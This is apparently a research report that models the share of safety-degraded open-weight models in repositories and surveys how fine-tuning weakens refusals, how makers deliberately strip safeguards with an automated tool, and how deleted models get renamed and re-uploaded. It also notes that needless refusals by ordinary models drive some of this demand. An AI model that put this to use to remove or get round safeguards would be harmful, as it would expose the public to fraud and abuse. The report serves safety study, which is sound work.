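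Something similar can happen in a repository where moderators catch only obvious damage. Suppose that 2% of derivations from intact models cause damage. Moderators delete the nine tenths of damaged models that are blatantly unsafe. The rest are subtly unsafe and lose only 1% of their successors. If subtly unsafe models never become blatantly unsafe, their replacement rate is 0.99, compared with 0.98 for intact models, so they eventually take over even though the average penalty on a newly degraded model is about 0.9.

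If further fine-tuning turns subtly unsafe models blatantly unsafe as often as it does intact models, the replacement rate of subtly unsafe models drops to 0.972. Intact models then settle at 78% of new models. An average penalty can therefore be misleading, because the outcome depends on how the least-penalized kind of degraded model fares over several generations.

#### When moderators can only handle so many

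All these calculations treat s as a constant. Wilke points out that the theory's conclusions don't apply when a type's fitness depends on how common the types are, and moderation could easily work that way. For example, a team that can delete a fixed number of models each month imposes a lighter penalty as degraded models become more common.

Suppose moderators recognize degraded models perfectly but can delete at most a fraction c of all new models per generation. If c is greater than the degrading rate u, they can eventually delete every degraded model, and the degraded share of new models settles at u. If c is smaller than u, the intact share is multiplied by (1 − u)/(1 − c) every generation and falls toward zero. For example, if u is 2%, being able to delete 2.1% of new models would be enough, but with a limit of 1.9% the intact models would eventually disappear.

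The load is the fraction of successors that the penalty has to remove in each generation to hold the share of degraded derivatives steady. By Haldane's theorem, below the threshold the load equals u at any value of s. Moderators who tolerate a large stock of degraded models therefore save no work in the long run.

#### Competition between parents

The penalty can also change the degrading rate if some base models' safety withstands fine-tuning better than others'. Suppose people build on model A 10% more often than on model B, but degrade A in 30% of derivations and B in 10%. With a penalty of 0.5, A's intact line has a replacement rate of 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, compared with 0.9 for B's. B's family gradually displaces A's, and the average degrading rate falls to 10%. With a penalty of 0.1, A's degraded derivatives have a replacement rate of 1.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.99, and they displace everything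 else.

Biologists call the success of a robust but less fit type "survival of the flattest", because the fitness landscape around it is flat and its mutants are nearly as fit as it is. Bull and colleagues cite demonstrations with simulated organisms and simulated RNA molecules. The effect could occur among open models only if developers kept choosing between the two families over many generations, so it is a possibility rather than a prediction. If it did occur, a heavy penalty would reduce the share of degraded derivatives both by removing degraded models and by favouring parents that are harder to degrade.

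### Restoring degraded models

So far, a degraded model has had only degraded descendants. If a fraction v of its derivatives are restored instead, the degraded models in the next generation come from two sources, u(1 − q) from intact parents and (1 − s)(1 − v)q from degraded ones. Dividing their sum by the average number of successors, 1 − sq, and setting the result equal to q gives

sq² − (s + u + (1 − s)v)q + u = 0.

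The degraded share is the smaller of the two solutions. When v = 0, the left side factors into (sq − u)(q − 1), so the solutions are u/s and 1. They cross at the error threshold, s = u.

With any restoration, the intact type never disappears. Bull and colleagues find no strict threshold in this case, although a population with very little back mutation behaves much like one with none. Near the threshold that exists without restoration, a small amount of restoration has a large effect. At u = s = 0.02, the degraded share is 100% without restoration, 50% with a restoration rate of 1%, and 8.5% with a rate of 20%.

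Geneticists can usually ignore this correction. Hermisson and colleagues estimate that it changes the load by about u²/s when mutation rates in both directions are small compared with the penalty. For a mutation rate of one in a million and a fitness penalty of 1%, the correction is a ten-thousandth of the load.

Open models may be very different. The next table uses a degrading rate of 0.6, close to the proportion that crossed the 10-point line in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

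| Penalty (s) | Degraded share, no restoration | Degraded share, restoration rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 73% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 63% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |

Without restoration, penalties up to 0.6 do not reduce the share of degraded derivatives at equilibrium. With restoration and no penalty (s = 0), degradation (u) and restoration (v) balance at a share of u/(u + v), and penalties up to 0.6 lower it only slightly.

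The conjecture is correct in this range. Starting from a degrading rate of 60%, a penalty of 0.3 and a restoration rate of 0.2, doubling the penalty reduces the degraded share from 73% to 70%, while halving the degrading rate reduces it to 51%. Doubling the restoration rate reduces it to 60%, which is also a larger effect than doubling the penalty. Haldane's theorem has little to do with this result and doesn't hold here, since the load at the starting values is 22%, far below the degrading rate, and depends on the penalty.

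Restoration stops mattering as the penalty s approaches 1, because a repository that deletes degraded derivatives also removes the chance that somebody will repair them. Deletion is still worthwhile in this mathematical model, since the share of degraded derivatives keeps falling as the penalty rises.

### Several kinds of damage

Suppose fine-tuning can damage many safety traits independently. Each derivation damages U more of them on average, and each damaged trait multiplies the number of successors by 1 − s. If nobody repairs anything, the earlier formula for mutation-free individuals applies, and the share of new models with no damage at all is

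e^(−U/s).

This share depends on the penalty too. With U at 0.02, it is 96% when s is 0.5, 82% when s is 0.1 and 37% when s is 0.02. The load stays at 1 − e^(−0.02), or just under 2%, in all three cases. Since U and s enter the formula for the share only as a ratio, halving one still has the same effect on the share as doubling the other.

The 37% differs from the result for the model with a single trait, which had no intact models left at those values, because a damaged model can now suffer further damage. It loses as many descendants to new damage as an undamaged model does, so being damaged already gives it no advantage. Bull and colleagues make the same observation about their own model, where a threshold exists only if the fitter type loses more of its offspring to mutation than the other type does.

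The exponential formula assumes a large number of traits. With only a few, the share of undamaged models is the product of the undamaged shares for each trait. Suppose there are three traits, each with a degrading rate of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.1. Then 80% of new models would be undamaged in any one trait, but only 51% would be undamaged in all three. A repository that tests only refusals would therefore overestimate how many of its models are undamaged in every trait, even if its test were perfect.

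### Harm to other people

Suppose each degraded model does an average amount of harm h to the public. The harm per new model is then

hq = hu/s,

provided that s is greater than u and nobody restores degraded models. Reducing the penalty from 0.5 to 0.1 leaves the load unchanged but multiplies the harm by five.

The distinction rarely arises in biology, because the harm a mutation does to its carriers is also what selects against it. When h equals s, the formula reduces to u. *The Age-Specific Force of Natural Selection and Walls of Death* (2008) extends this cancellation to models of ageing in which mutations raise the risk of death at particular ages.

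A degraded model harms people who have no say in whether other developers build on it. For example, it may help a fraudster write convincing messages to victims. Its penalty could be close to zero even though its harm is large, or the penalty could be large and the harm close to zero if developers avoid the model because it is slow.

Haldane's cancellation would apply again if penalties were proportional to harm. Suppose one kind of degraded model does 1 unit of harm and another does 10, and each arises in 2% of derivations. If both face a penalty of 0.1, they contribute 0.2 and 2 units of harm per new model. With penalties of 0.05 and 0.5, each contributes 0.4 units, because the more harmful kind is now ten times rarer than the milder kind. Total harm falls from 2.2 units to 0.8, even though the milder kind's contribution doubles. Penalties can't stay proportional to harm once they reach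 1, so the worst models would need some other safeguard.

In practice, a penalty also applies only to harm that a test or a user can detect, so strengthening it may not reduce the harm they miss. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), raising the selection pressure from 1 to 15 slightly lowered the models' average true value, from −0.058 to −0.083.

### Counting a repository month by month

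Generations are hard to observe in a repository because it holds models of all ages at once. In calendar time, the distinction between load and share becomes one between a flow and a stock. If the stock of unsafe models is steady, as many unsafe models are removed each month as are uploaded. This is true whether moderators take days or years to act, so we can't tell from the number of removals how many unsafe models are online.

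The stock follows from a theorem about queues. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* states that the average number of items in a system equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. The theorem holds for any pattern of arrivals and any spread of waiting times, as long as the system is in a steady state. Muller's fleet of delivery trucks is an example.

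Suppose a repository receives 10,000 models a month, of which 200 are degraded, and intact models stay online for 50 months on average.

| Average time a degraded model stays online | Removals per month | Degraded models online | Share of all models online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 200 | 200 | 0.04% |
| 5 months | 200 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 50 months | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |

A repository that published only its monthly removals would report 200 in all three cases. To estimate the stock, outsiders would also need to know how long the removed models had been online.

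Halving the number of degraded uploads halves the stock, and so does removing them twice as fast. The table understates the benefit of faster removal because it holds uploads constant. A degraded model that stays online longer gives people more time to build on it, and many of its derivatives will be degraded too.

Human genetics offers some evidence that stronger selection shortens the time a harmful variant stays in a population. The University of Utah's *Genetic load* (2024), a set of lecture slides, describes a survey of more than a million sites where people differ in the protein-coding DNA of 6,500 people. The more methods classified a mutation as harmful, the younger it tended to be. Harmful mutations keep arising, but selection removes most of them before they get old.

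A growing repository isn't in a steady state, and its removals lag behind its uploads. If degraded uploads grow by 5% a month and each degraded model stays online for ten months on average, with the same chance of removal every month, removals equal about two thirds of current degraded uploads. This shortfall would appear even if moderators were working as fast as before, though it could be mistaken for lax moderation.

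## How often does ordinary fine-tuning weaken a model's safety?

For fine-tuning not meant to affect safety, estimates of the degrading rate u run from about 6% to about 60% under the 10-point definition, depending mostly on the training data. Training a model on a narrow task, such as school mathematics, seldom weakens its refusals, while training it on a broad set of instructions and answers usually does. The range is wide because little is known about how common each kind of training is among the models people upload.

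Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety by accident. That year, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two general sets of instructions and answers. According to Fraser and colleagues, both models then gave more harmful responses on average, although the data were innocuous. Estimating how often this happens requires many models, datasets and repeated runs, and experiments of that size are recent.

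### Broad instructions and narrow tasks

The most useful count comes from Cao and colleagues, who found that 84 of their 138 fine-tunes crossed the 10-point line. In 120 of the runs, they used LoRA with identical settings to train eight chat models on five datasets, with three random seeds per combination. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests) contain varied instructions, while GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions) each contain a single task. The table shows how many of the three runs for each model and dataset produced a degraded model.

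| Model | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA | Total of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Ministral-8B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
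| All models | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 3 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 66 of 120 |

The instruction datasets degraded 63 of 72 models, or 88%. The single-task datasets degraded 3 of 48, or 6%, and all three were OLMo models trained on mathematics.

The other 18 runs updated all the weights of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the three instruction datasets. All 18 produced degraded models, as did all 18 LoRA runs with the same models and data. But the degradation was worse after full fine-tuning. The Llama model complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and with 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning.

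Keeping fine-tuning short does little to protect a model's safety. Cao and colleagues tracked harmful compliance during LoRA runs. In the runs that ended in a degraded model, the median rise was 9 points after 200 training examples, 18 points after 400, and 22 points at the end of training, after 1,600.

The nine instruction-trained models that stayed under the line still moved 2 to 10 points towards it. A second round of fine-tuning could push some of them over. The experiment covered only one round, so the degrading rate may be higher in later generations.

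The degraded models could still recognize harmful requests. For each original model, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal activity. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tunes. At the end of the request, the probe worked about as well in all 138 fine-tunes as in the originals. Just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the degraded models. Fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the link between recognizing harm and refusing, although the experiment doesn't prove that this change causes the extra compliance.

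That step may be fragile because of how developers teach models to refuse. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of one Llama model's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Their experiments suggest that a model learns a stock refusal much like any other fixed sentence, with little connection to the content of the request, so later training easily overwrites it.

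Safety training with answers tailored to each request held up better, but not well. A Mistral model trained this way gave harmful answers to 10.5% of test requests before further ordinary fine-tuning and 70.1% afterward. Of the nine kinds of safety training that Zhang and colleagues tried on the model, this one had the lowest rate of harmful answers after the fine-tuning.

### Why the rate varies between experiments

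Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of data. The average refusal rate over seven tests fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data, and by at least 10 percentage points in 11 of the 16 (69%). Mathematics data again did little damage, with falls of 0 to 5.6 points, while Dolly lowered every model's rate by 26 to 44 points. The effect of programming data ranged from 0.3 points for a Qwen model to 64.5 points for a Llama model. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the variation.

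Even medical data is too broad a category to have a single degrading rate. None of the 24 models that Cao and colleagues trained on medical exam questions counted as degraded. To make a clinical assistant, Seth and colleagues trained a Llama model on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on one standard test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to synthesize illegal substances.

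The assistant's score on medical questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a developer who tested only medical knowledge wouldn't have noticed the problem. The format of the data may explain the contrast with exam questions. Exam questions have short, fixed answers, while consultations train a model to respond helpfully to whatever a person asks.

A general safety test can also miss damage in the area where people will use the model. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned another model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals of general harmful requests fell by only 4 points, so it would still be classified as intact. But its refusal rate for prompts meant to make it discriminate between borrowers fell from 8.3% to zero. The share of its responses containing justifications based on characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%.

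#### An experiment with no consistent loss

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues analysed 235 fine-tunes of four chat models on two popular conversation datasets. Safety fell by an average of 2.58 points on a 100-point scale, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Many models can become less safe even when the average change is near zero, because gains in other models offset their losses. Among models trained on example answers, the usual method, the standard deviation of the change was 9.85 points. If changes followed a bell curve with that spread around the overall average, about 23% of models would lose 10 points or more. This estimate is rough because the real changes didn't follow a bell curve, and the researchers excluded 29 of their 264 models for producing errors or losing too much of their conversational ability.

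The losses occurred mainly with prompt tuning and P-tuning, which leave the model's weights unchanged and learn extra input to add to each request. LoRA and a similar method called IA³ tended to preserve safety or improve it slightly. The standard deviation for IA³ was about 3 points, so a loss of 10 points would be very unusual.

The LoRA results are hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' finding that LoRA degraded more than half of their models. The training data may partly explain the difference. Other chat assistants wrote the answers in both conversation datasets, so the answers may have resembled what the models would have said, and Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers did little harm. The settings also differed, although Taraghi and colleagues found that the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, had little effect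 on safety. Overall safety did fall significantly when they fine-tuned 96 more models on Code-Alpaca.

A model's family name also doesn't predict how well its safety will last. Gemma was the only one of the four models Taraghi and colleagues tested that had a significant average loss of safety, but a newer Gemma was the most resistant of the eight that Cao and colleagues tested. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised OLMo-2's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points but left Llama-3.1's at 0.3%. Fraser and colleagues report that earlier researchers found the same problems weakened the safety of a Llama 2 chat model.

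#### Differences due to measurement

Part of the variation comes from the choice of test. One of Seth and colleagues' medical fine-tunes refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard test and 22.1% in another. The results also depend on the margin used to count a model as degraded. Nine Qwen3-32B models count as degraded at a margin of 10 points, and three at 15.

Repeating a test can also change the result. Fraser and colleagues worked with 150 checkpoints, copies of a small Llama model and a Mistral model saved at different stages of fine-tuning. When they gave the same model the same 440 unsafe instructions five times, its score varied, and fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than the originals'. Chat models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more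 harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

The size of the effect varied much more than its direction. Both models became substantially more harmful on average after training on either Alpaca or Dolly. Further passes through the data either raised the harm or left it unchanged.

### Fine-tunes that people have published

These researchers all trained the models themselves, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published. They started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face and narrowed them to about 1,300 with a keyword filter. They then had a language model rate each one's documentation and picked a varied selection by hand from the highest rated. Their main comparison includes eleven published derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

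Two of the eleven models were deliberately unsafe. Of the other nine, two lost at least 10 points on a set of safety tests (14.2 and 13.5), four lost between 1 and 6 points, and three gained points. Counting only the losses of at least 10 points, the degrading rate is 22%. The nine were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%. Han and Takahashi caution against reading their averages as rates for the whole repository.

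The measurements were also noisy. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. The original Llama model scored 55.8 out of 100 for safety, so its derivatives' scores could fall less far than those of a safer model's derivatives. Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives each of an 8-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter model. The derivatives' average safety score was 1.4 points above the original's for the smaller model and 2.3 points below it for the larger one.

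Published medical models show no consistent loss of safety either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 of them with general-purpose counterparts. Seven had fewer safety violations, and the average violation rate was 3.4 points lower for the medical models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma was less safe, and the 27-billion-parameter version was safer.

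These samples suggest that experiments on Alpaca and Dolly may overstate the rate among uploads, possibly because people upload different kinds of models. Taraghi and colleagues collected the settings of 49,982 adapters on Hugging Face. About 96% used LoRA, so laboratory experiments with LoRA resemble common practice in that respect. But the five most frequently named training datasets accounted for at most 2% of the adapters, and three of the five were for narrow tasks such as classifying tweets or news articles. If most of the rest also involve narrow tasks, the degrading rate could be close to the bottom of the range.

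Researchers count every run, but uploaders may discard a model that behaves strangely instead of publishing it. Discarding these would remove some badly damaged models, but probably not those that chat well and have only stopped refusing harmful requests. Some published models may also have had safety examples mixed into their training data.

Other differences could make uploads less safe than laboratory models. Cao and colleagues used only 1,600 training examples per run, and many uploaders probably use more. Some uploaders start from a model someone else has already fine-tuned.

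Some uploads don't fit the definition. Taraghi and colleagues found 1,757 adapters for GPT-2, an early model that its developers never trained to refuse harmful requests. Its derivatives have no refusals to lose, so they would count as intact however unsafe they are. Including them in a survey would lower the estimate of u even though no model was any safer.

### When fine-tuning makes a model safer

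If ordinary fine-tuning sometimes repaired degraded models by accident, it would contribute to the restoration rate v. Measuring v requires starting from degraded parents, which none of these experiments did. They do show how often fine-tuning makes reasonably safe models safer.

Large safety gains seem to be rare. The largest reduction in harmful compliance among Cao and colleagues' 138 fine-tunes was 5.6 percentage points. However, seven of their eight original models complied with fewer than 10% of harmful requests, so those models could not have improved by 10 points. Fraser and colleagues saw one small gain after training a Llama model for one pass on its own answers to the Dolly questions. After several more passes, the model was slightly less safe than the original.

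One of the nine published models in Han and Takahashi's sample, Qwen3-1.7B-FC, gained more than 10 points for safety. It scored 18.5 points higher than its parent, but largely because it refused more requests of every kind, and its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7 points. Vikhr-Instruct is a better example of a real improvement. Its safety score rose by 6.2 points, and its handling of harmless requests barely changed.

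The closest evidence on degraded parents comes from the Mistral model that Taraghi and colleagues used. Its developers had released it without specific safety training, and it scored 55 out of 100 for safety before fine-tuning, compared with 84 to 94 for the other three models. LoRA and IA³ often made it safer, while P-tuning caused some of the largest losses in the experiment. A model with weak safeguards can therefore become safer when fine-tuned on ordinary conversation data. But a model that never had strong safeguards may respond differently from one that lost them, so this result doesn't give a value for v. Deliberate repair could make v much larger.

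### The penalty needed to keep most models intact

From here on, the low estimate of u is 6%, the rate for single-task data in Cao and colleagues' experiment. The high estimate is 60%, roughly the rate across all their runs. By their figures, u would be 60% if about two thirds of LoRA fine-tunes used instruction datasets and the rest used single-task ones, and 88% if all of them used instruction datasets.

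With no restoration, the degraded share of new models is q = u/s. Intact models are the majority when q is below one half, which requires a penalty s greater than 2u. Among the models that survive the penalty, intact models are the majority when s is greater than 2u/(1 + u).

| Degrading rate (u) | Basis | Penalty needed for an intact majority of new models | Penalty needed for an intact majority of survivors |
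|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Single-task data | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 22% | Nine published models | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 60% | All of Cao and colleagues' runs | Impossible | 0.75 |
| 88% | Instruction data | Impossible | 0.94 |

At the low estimate, most new models would be intact if degraded models left just over 12% fewer successors than intact ones. At the high estimate, this penalty would have to exceed 120%, but it can't exceed 100%. Intact models could then be a majority only among the survivors, and only if the penalty were above 75%.

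Restoration could change the result for new models only if it were very common. With u at 60% and no penalty, v would have to exceed 60% for most models to be intact, and adding a penalty wouldn't lower that requirement. None of the evidence on accidental improvement suggests a rate near that high.

These values of u apply to fine-tunes. Including compressed copies would lower the average if most of them preserve their parent's behaviour. For example, if half of all derivations were compressions that never damaged safety, the high estimate would drop to 30%, and a penalty just above 0.6 would keep most new models intact. That average would be misleading if people rarely build on compressed copies, because the long-run share depends on the models that have descendants.

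## What changes when safety is removed on purpose?

The degrading rate u is no longer constant. Haldane could treat the mutation rate as fixed because it depends on chemistry and doesn't fall when a gene's carriers fare worse. But people strip a model's safeguards on purpose more often when others want the result and when tools make it easy, and perhaps less often when they expect a penalty. In the recipe example, some cooks would add the extra salt because their guests asked for it.

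The formula q = u/s still works for any given u and s, but when people remove safety on purpose, raising the penalty s may also change the removal rate u. There is fairly good evidence that easier tools lead to more deliberate removal, but only weak evidence that penalties discourage it.

### Counting deliberate removals

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published, which gave them 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then sorted these into repackaged copies, merges, datasets, false hits and original models whose safeguards someone had intentionally removed. It labelled 3,471 as originals, which at least 1,055 producers had published between January 2024 and early March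 2026.

Of the producers who removed safety on purpose, 61% published only one model. They account for about 19% of the originals, while the 22 most active producers account for 31%.

GPT-5 labelled the candidate models in one pass, and nobody compared its labels with human judgements or measured how many models it wrongly included or missed. The search covered one platform and worked best for models whose makers advertise their changes.

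A separate keyword search, reported in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), gives a partial check. It found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 2025, including copies. That is the same order of magnitude as the 12,360 that 10a Labs found six months later, also including copies. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models on 50 unsafe prompts, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Given that gap, most of the 20 would probably count as degraded under the 10-point definition.

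Hugging Face held over 2 million models at the time, so Sokhansanj's count is about 0.4% of the total. The fraction among chat models must be higher, because many of the 2 million never had refusals to remove. Let d be the fraction of derivations from intact parents that deliberately remove safeguards, and a the fraction of the rest that damage them by accident. Then

u = d + (1 − d)a.

If d is 1% and a is 6% (the low estimate for ordinary fine-tuning), u is 6.9%. Most of the degrading rate would still come from accidents.

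### A new tool as a natural experiment

In late 2025, the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free tool that automates safety removal. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it, 3.8 times as many. The total number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. The tool produced no models in October and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals.

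The tool probably doesn't explain the whole rise. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or roughly 180 a month if production ran at the average rate. That leaves about 155 a month not attributed to the tool, well above the earlier average of 89. Some of these may also come from the tool, since many uploaders don't record how they made their models. But demand was already growing months before the release, as new applications built on such models began to multiply in mid-2025. Sokhansanj also found that production tends to jump when developers publish major new base models.

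Another possible bias is that the researchers could find only models still online, and older uploads had had more time to disappear. If these models last ten months on average, with the same chance of removal every month, a steady stream of uploads would look like a threefold rise. If they last 50 months on average, it would look like a rise of about 30%. This bias could explain part of the overall increase, but not the sudden appearance of the tool's own models.

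If the whole increase is real and the penalty stays the same, the number of these models online should eventually rise 3.8-fold too. How fast it rises depends on how long each model stays up. The table assumes the number online had stabilized under the old rate before the tool appeared.

| Average time online | Models online before | After 4.5 months | Eventually | Time to complete 95% of the rise |
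|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89 | 335 | 338 | 3 months |
| 5 months | 445 | 1,184 | 1,690 | 15 months |
| 20 months | 1,780 | 2,783 | 6,760 | 5 years |

If models stay online for 20 months, a March 2026 count would have included only a fifth of the eventual increase. If nobody removes them, the number grows by 338 every month without leveling off.

Published counts of models with safety removed on purpose have grown. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models under one common label for them in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Some of that growth may come from makers using the label more often. Nobody measured the penalty over the same period, so these counts can't confirm the prediction.

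The degraded share q would rise gradually over generations of models. If u increased 3.8-fold, from 2% to 7.6%, with s at 0.1, q would eventually climb from 20% to 76%, but it would reach only 32% after three generations and 48% after ten.

If deliberate removal (d) became more common, u would rise proportionally much less, because u also includes accidents. With accidents at 6%, a rise in d from 1% to 3.8% takes u from 6.9% to 9.6%. With accidents at 60%, the high estimate, the same rise takes u only from 60.4% to 61.5%. The harm could still grow considerably if deliberately modified models comply with more dangerous requests than accidentally damaged ones.

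Image models are a second example of technology raising production. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) describes a drastic increase in models for imitating real people in August 2024, when a new base model called Flux came out. It attributes the rapid rise mainly to efficient fine-tuning, which let people make such models with little time, computing power or expertise. The trend may well continue. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, cite some evidence that getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

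### Why people do it

Weidmann objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable for everyone, and told NPR that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent. He sees a language model as a tool for retrieving information, much like a search engine, and expects criminals to use it as they use other tools.

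Others give practical reasons. Security researchers use models without safeguards to study attacks, and a terrorism researcher told NPR that police might use them to simulate possible plots. Many users complain that ordinary models refuse harmless requests, and Al Hasan and Biswas's tests with such prompts gave the complaint some support.

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models. It groups 34 remarks under censorship. In 26 of them, commenters argued that models shouldn't be censored, and one gave the reason that uncensored models reason better. In the other eight, commenters said that uncensored models give a truer picture of people. The sample is small, and people who use modified models may have different reasons from those who make them.

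Some makers remove safety for money. Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, lets users offer payment for a model or picture they want. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 of these offers from October 2023 to January 2025. Users had awarded the payment in 84.1% of cases. Requests for explicit content grew steadily and became the majority. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an unrestricted language model from a well-known maker.

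The uses of these models are less reassuring than the public arguments for making them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend models without safeguards. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous.

These motives determine what would change u. Someone annoyed by needless refusals might stop modifying models if the originals refused less often. Sokhansanj suggests that letting communities or individuals adjust a model's values could reduce the demand for fully unrestricted models, though nobody has tested this. Adjustable values probably wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to companies setting any limits, and certainly not a fraudster.

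### When penalties change what makers do

Suppose u is 2% and s is 0.1, so 20% of new models are degraded. If a repository then doubles the penalty, s, to 0.2, the result depends on how makers react.

| Makers' reaction | Degrading rate (u) | Degraded share (q) |
|---|---|---|
| u halves | 1% | 5% |
| No reaction | 2% | 10% |
| u rises by half | 3% | 15% |
| u doubles | 4% | 20% |
| u triples | 6% | 30% |

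In the first row, the penalty removes degraded models faster and discourages people from making new ones, so the share falls to a quarter of its original level. In the last row, the stricter policy increases the share. The policy breaks even if u doubles, so a ban would have to provoke a very strong reaction before it did more harm than good.

The load equals u in every row, so Haldane's formula still holds. But u now depends on the penalty s, so the load does too. This makes the conjecture less useful as a guide to policy, because a repository that raises s may be unable to hold u fixed.

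Deterrence can even work without changing s, for example if a fine discourages the next maker and so lowers u.

Accidents are harder to deter because people who damage safeguards unintentionally often don't know it. If half of the 2% is accidental, halving deliberate removal lowers u only to 1.5%. With the penalty doubled, q would be 7.5% instead of 5%. A penalty might also persuade careful uploaders to test their models before publishing, which would reduce accidental damage.

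Deleting a model is unlikely to deter its maker much if replacing it is easy, and NPR reports that Weidmann's tool can finish in a few minutes. Losing an account also matters little to someone who publishes only one model, but it would matter more to the 22 producers who made 31% of the originals, particularly those who value their reputation or earn money from their work.

#### What happened when Civitai tightened its rules

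The best evidence on deterrence comes from image models. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 such models from eight platforms, all advertised for uses that at least one platform prohibits or restricts. Most produce sexual images, and many imitate copyrighted characters. Making one of these models differs from removing a chat model's refusals, but in both cases the maker has to decide whether to publish something that a platform may delete.

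Civitai introduced stricter rules on 23 April 2025. Its users published 451 of these models in April and 446 in May, a fall of about 1%. This seems to fit the row with no reaction. But the comparison is crude because it covers one month on either side and has no control group. The search also relied on makers describing their models openly, so it would miss anyone who responded to the rules by hiding a model's purpose.

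The new rules had an immediate effect on CivArchive, a site that publishes no content policy. A large batch of Civitai's models appeared there the next day, and that day accounted for 79% of the prohibited models dated that month on the site. CivArchive lists models from other platforms and links to their files, so the jump shows people preserving existing models, which weakens the penalty. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but it would affect u only if makers were taking new work elsewhere, which the jump doesn't show.

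In May 2025, Civitai banned all models of real people. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) attributes the ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, and that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under generic names such as "Test model". The known re-uploads are therefore at most about a tenth of the deleted models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) points out that the ban also couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded. These figures don't show whether people made fewer new models of real people after the ban, so they aren't enough to estimate deterrence.

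A ban can also mobilize people. Hundreds joined a chat channel to save the deleted models, and some shared software for re-uploading them in batches. This shows how a ban could make later evasion easier, though it doesn't prove that demand for new models increased. Weidmann is already preparing to keep his tool available in case platforms start deleting the models people make with it.

Evidence on language models is mostly anecdotal. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a model that Hugging Face removed in early October 2026, after its maker marketed it for cyberattacks. In November, the same maker was still offering several unrestricted models, including a version of the deleted model renamed to remove the reference to attacks.

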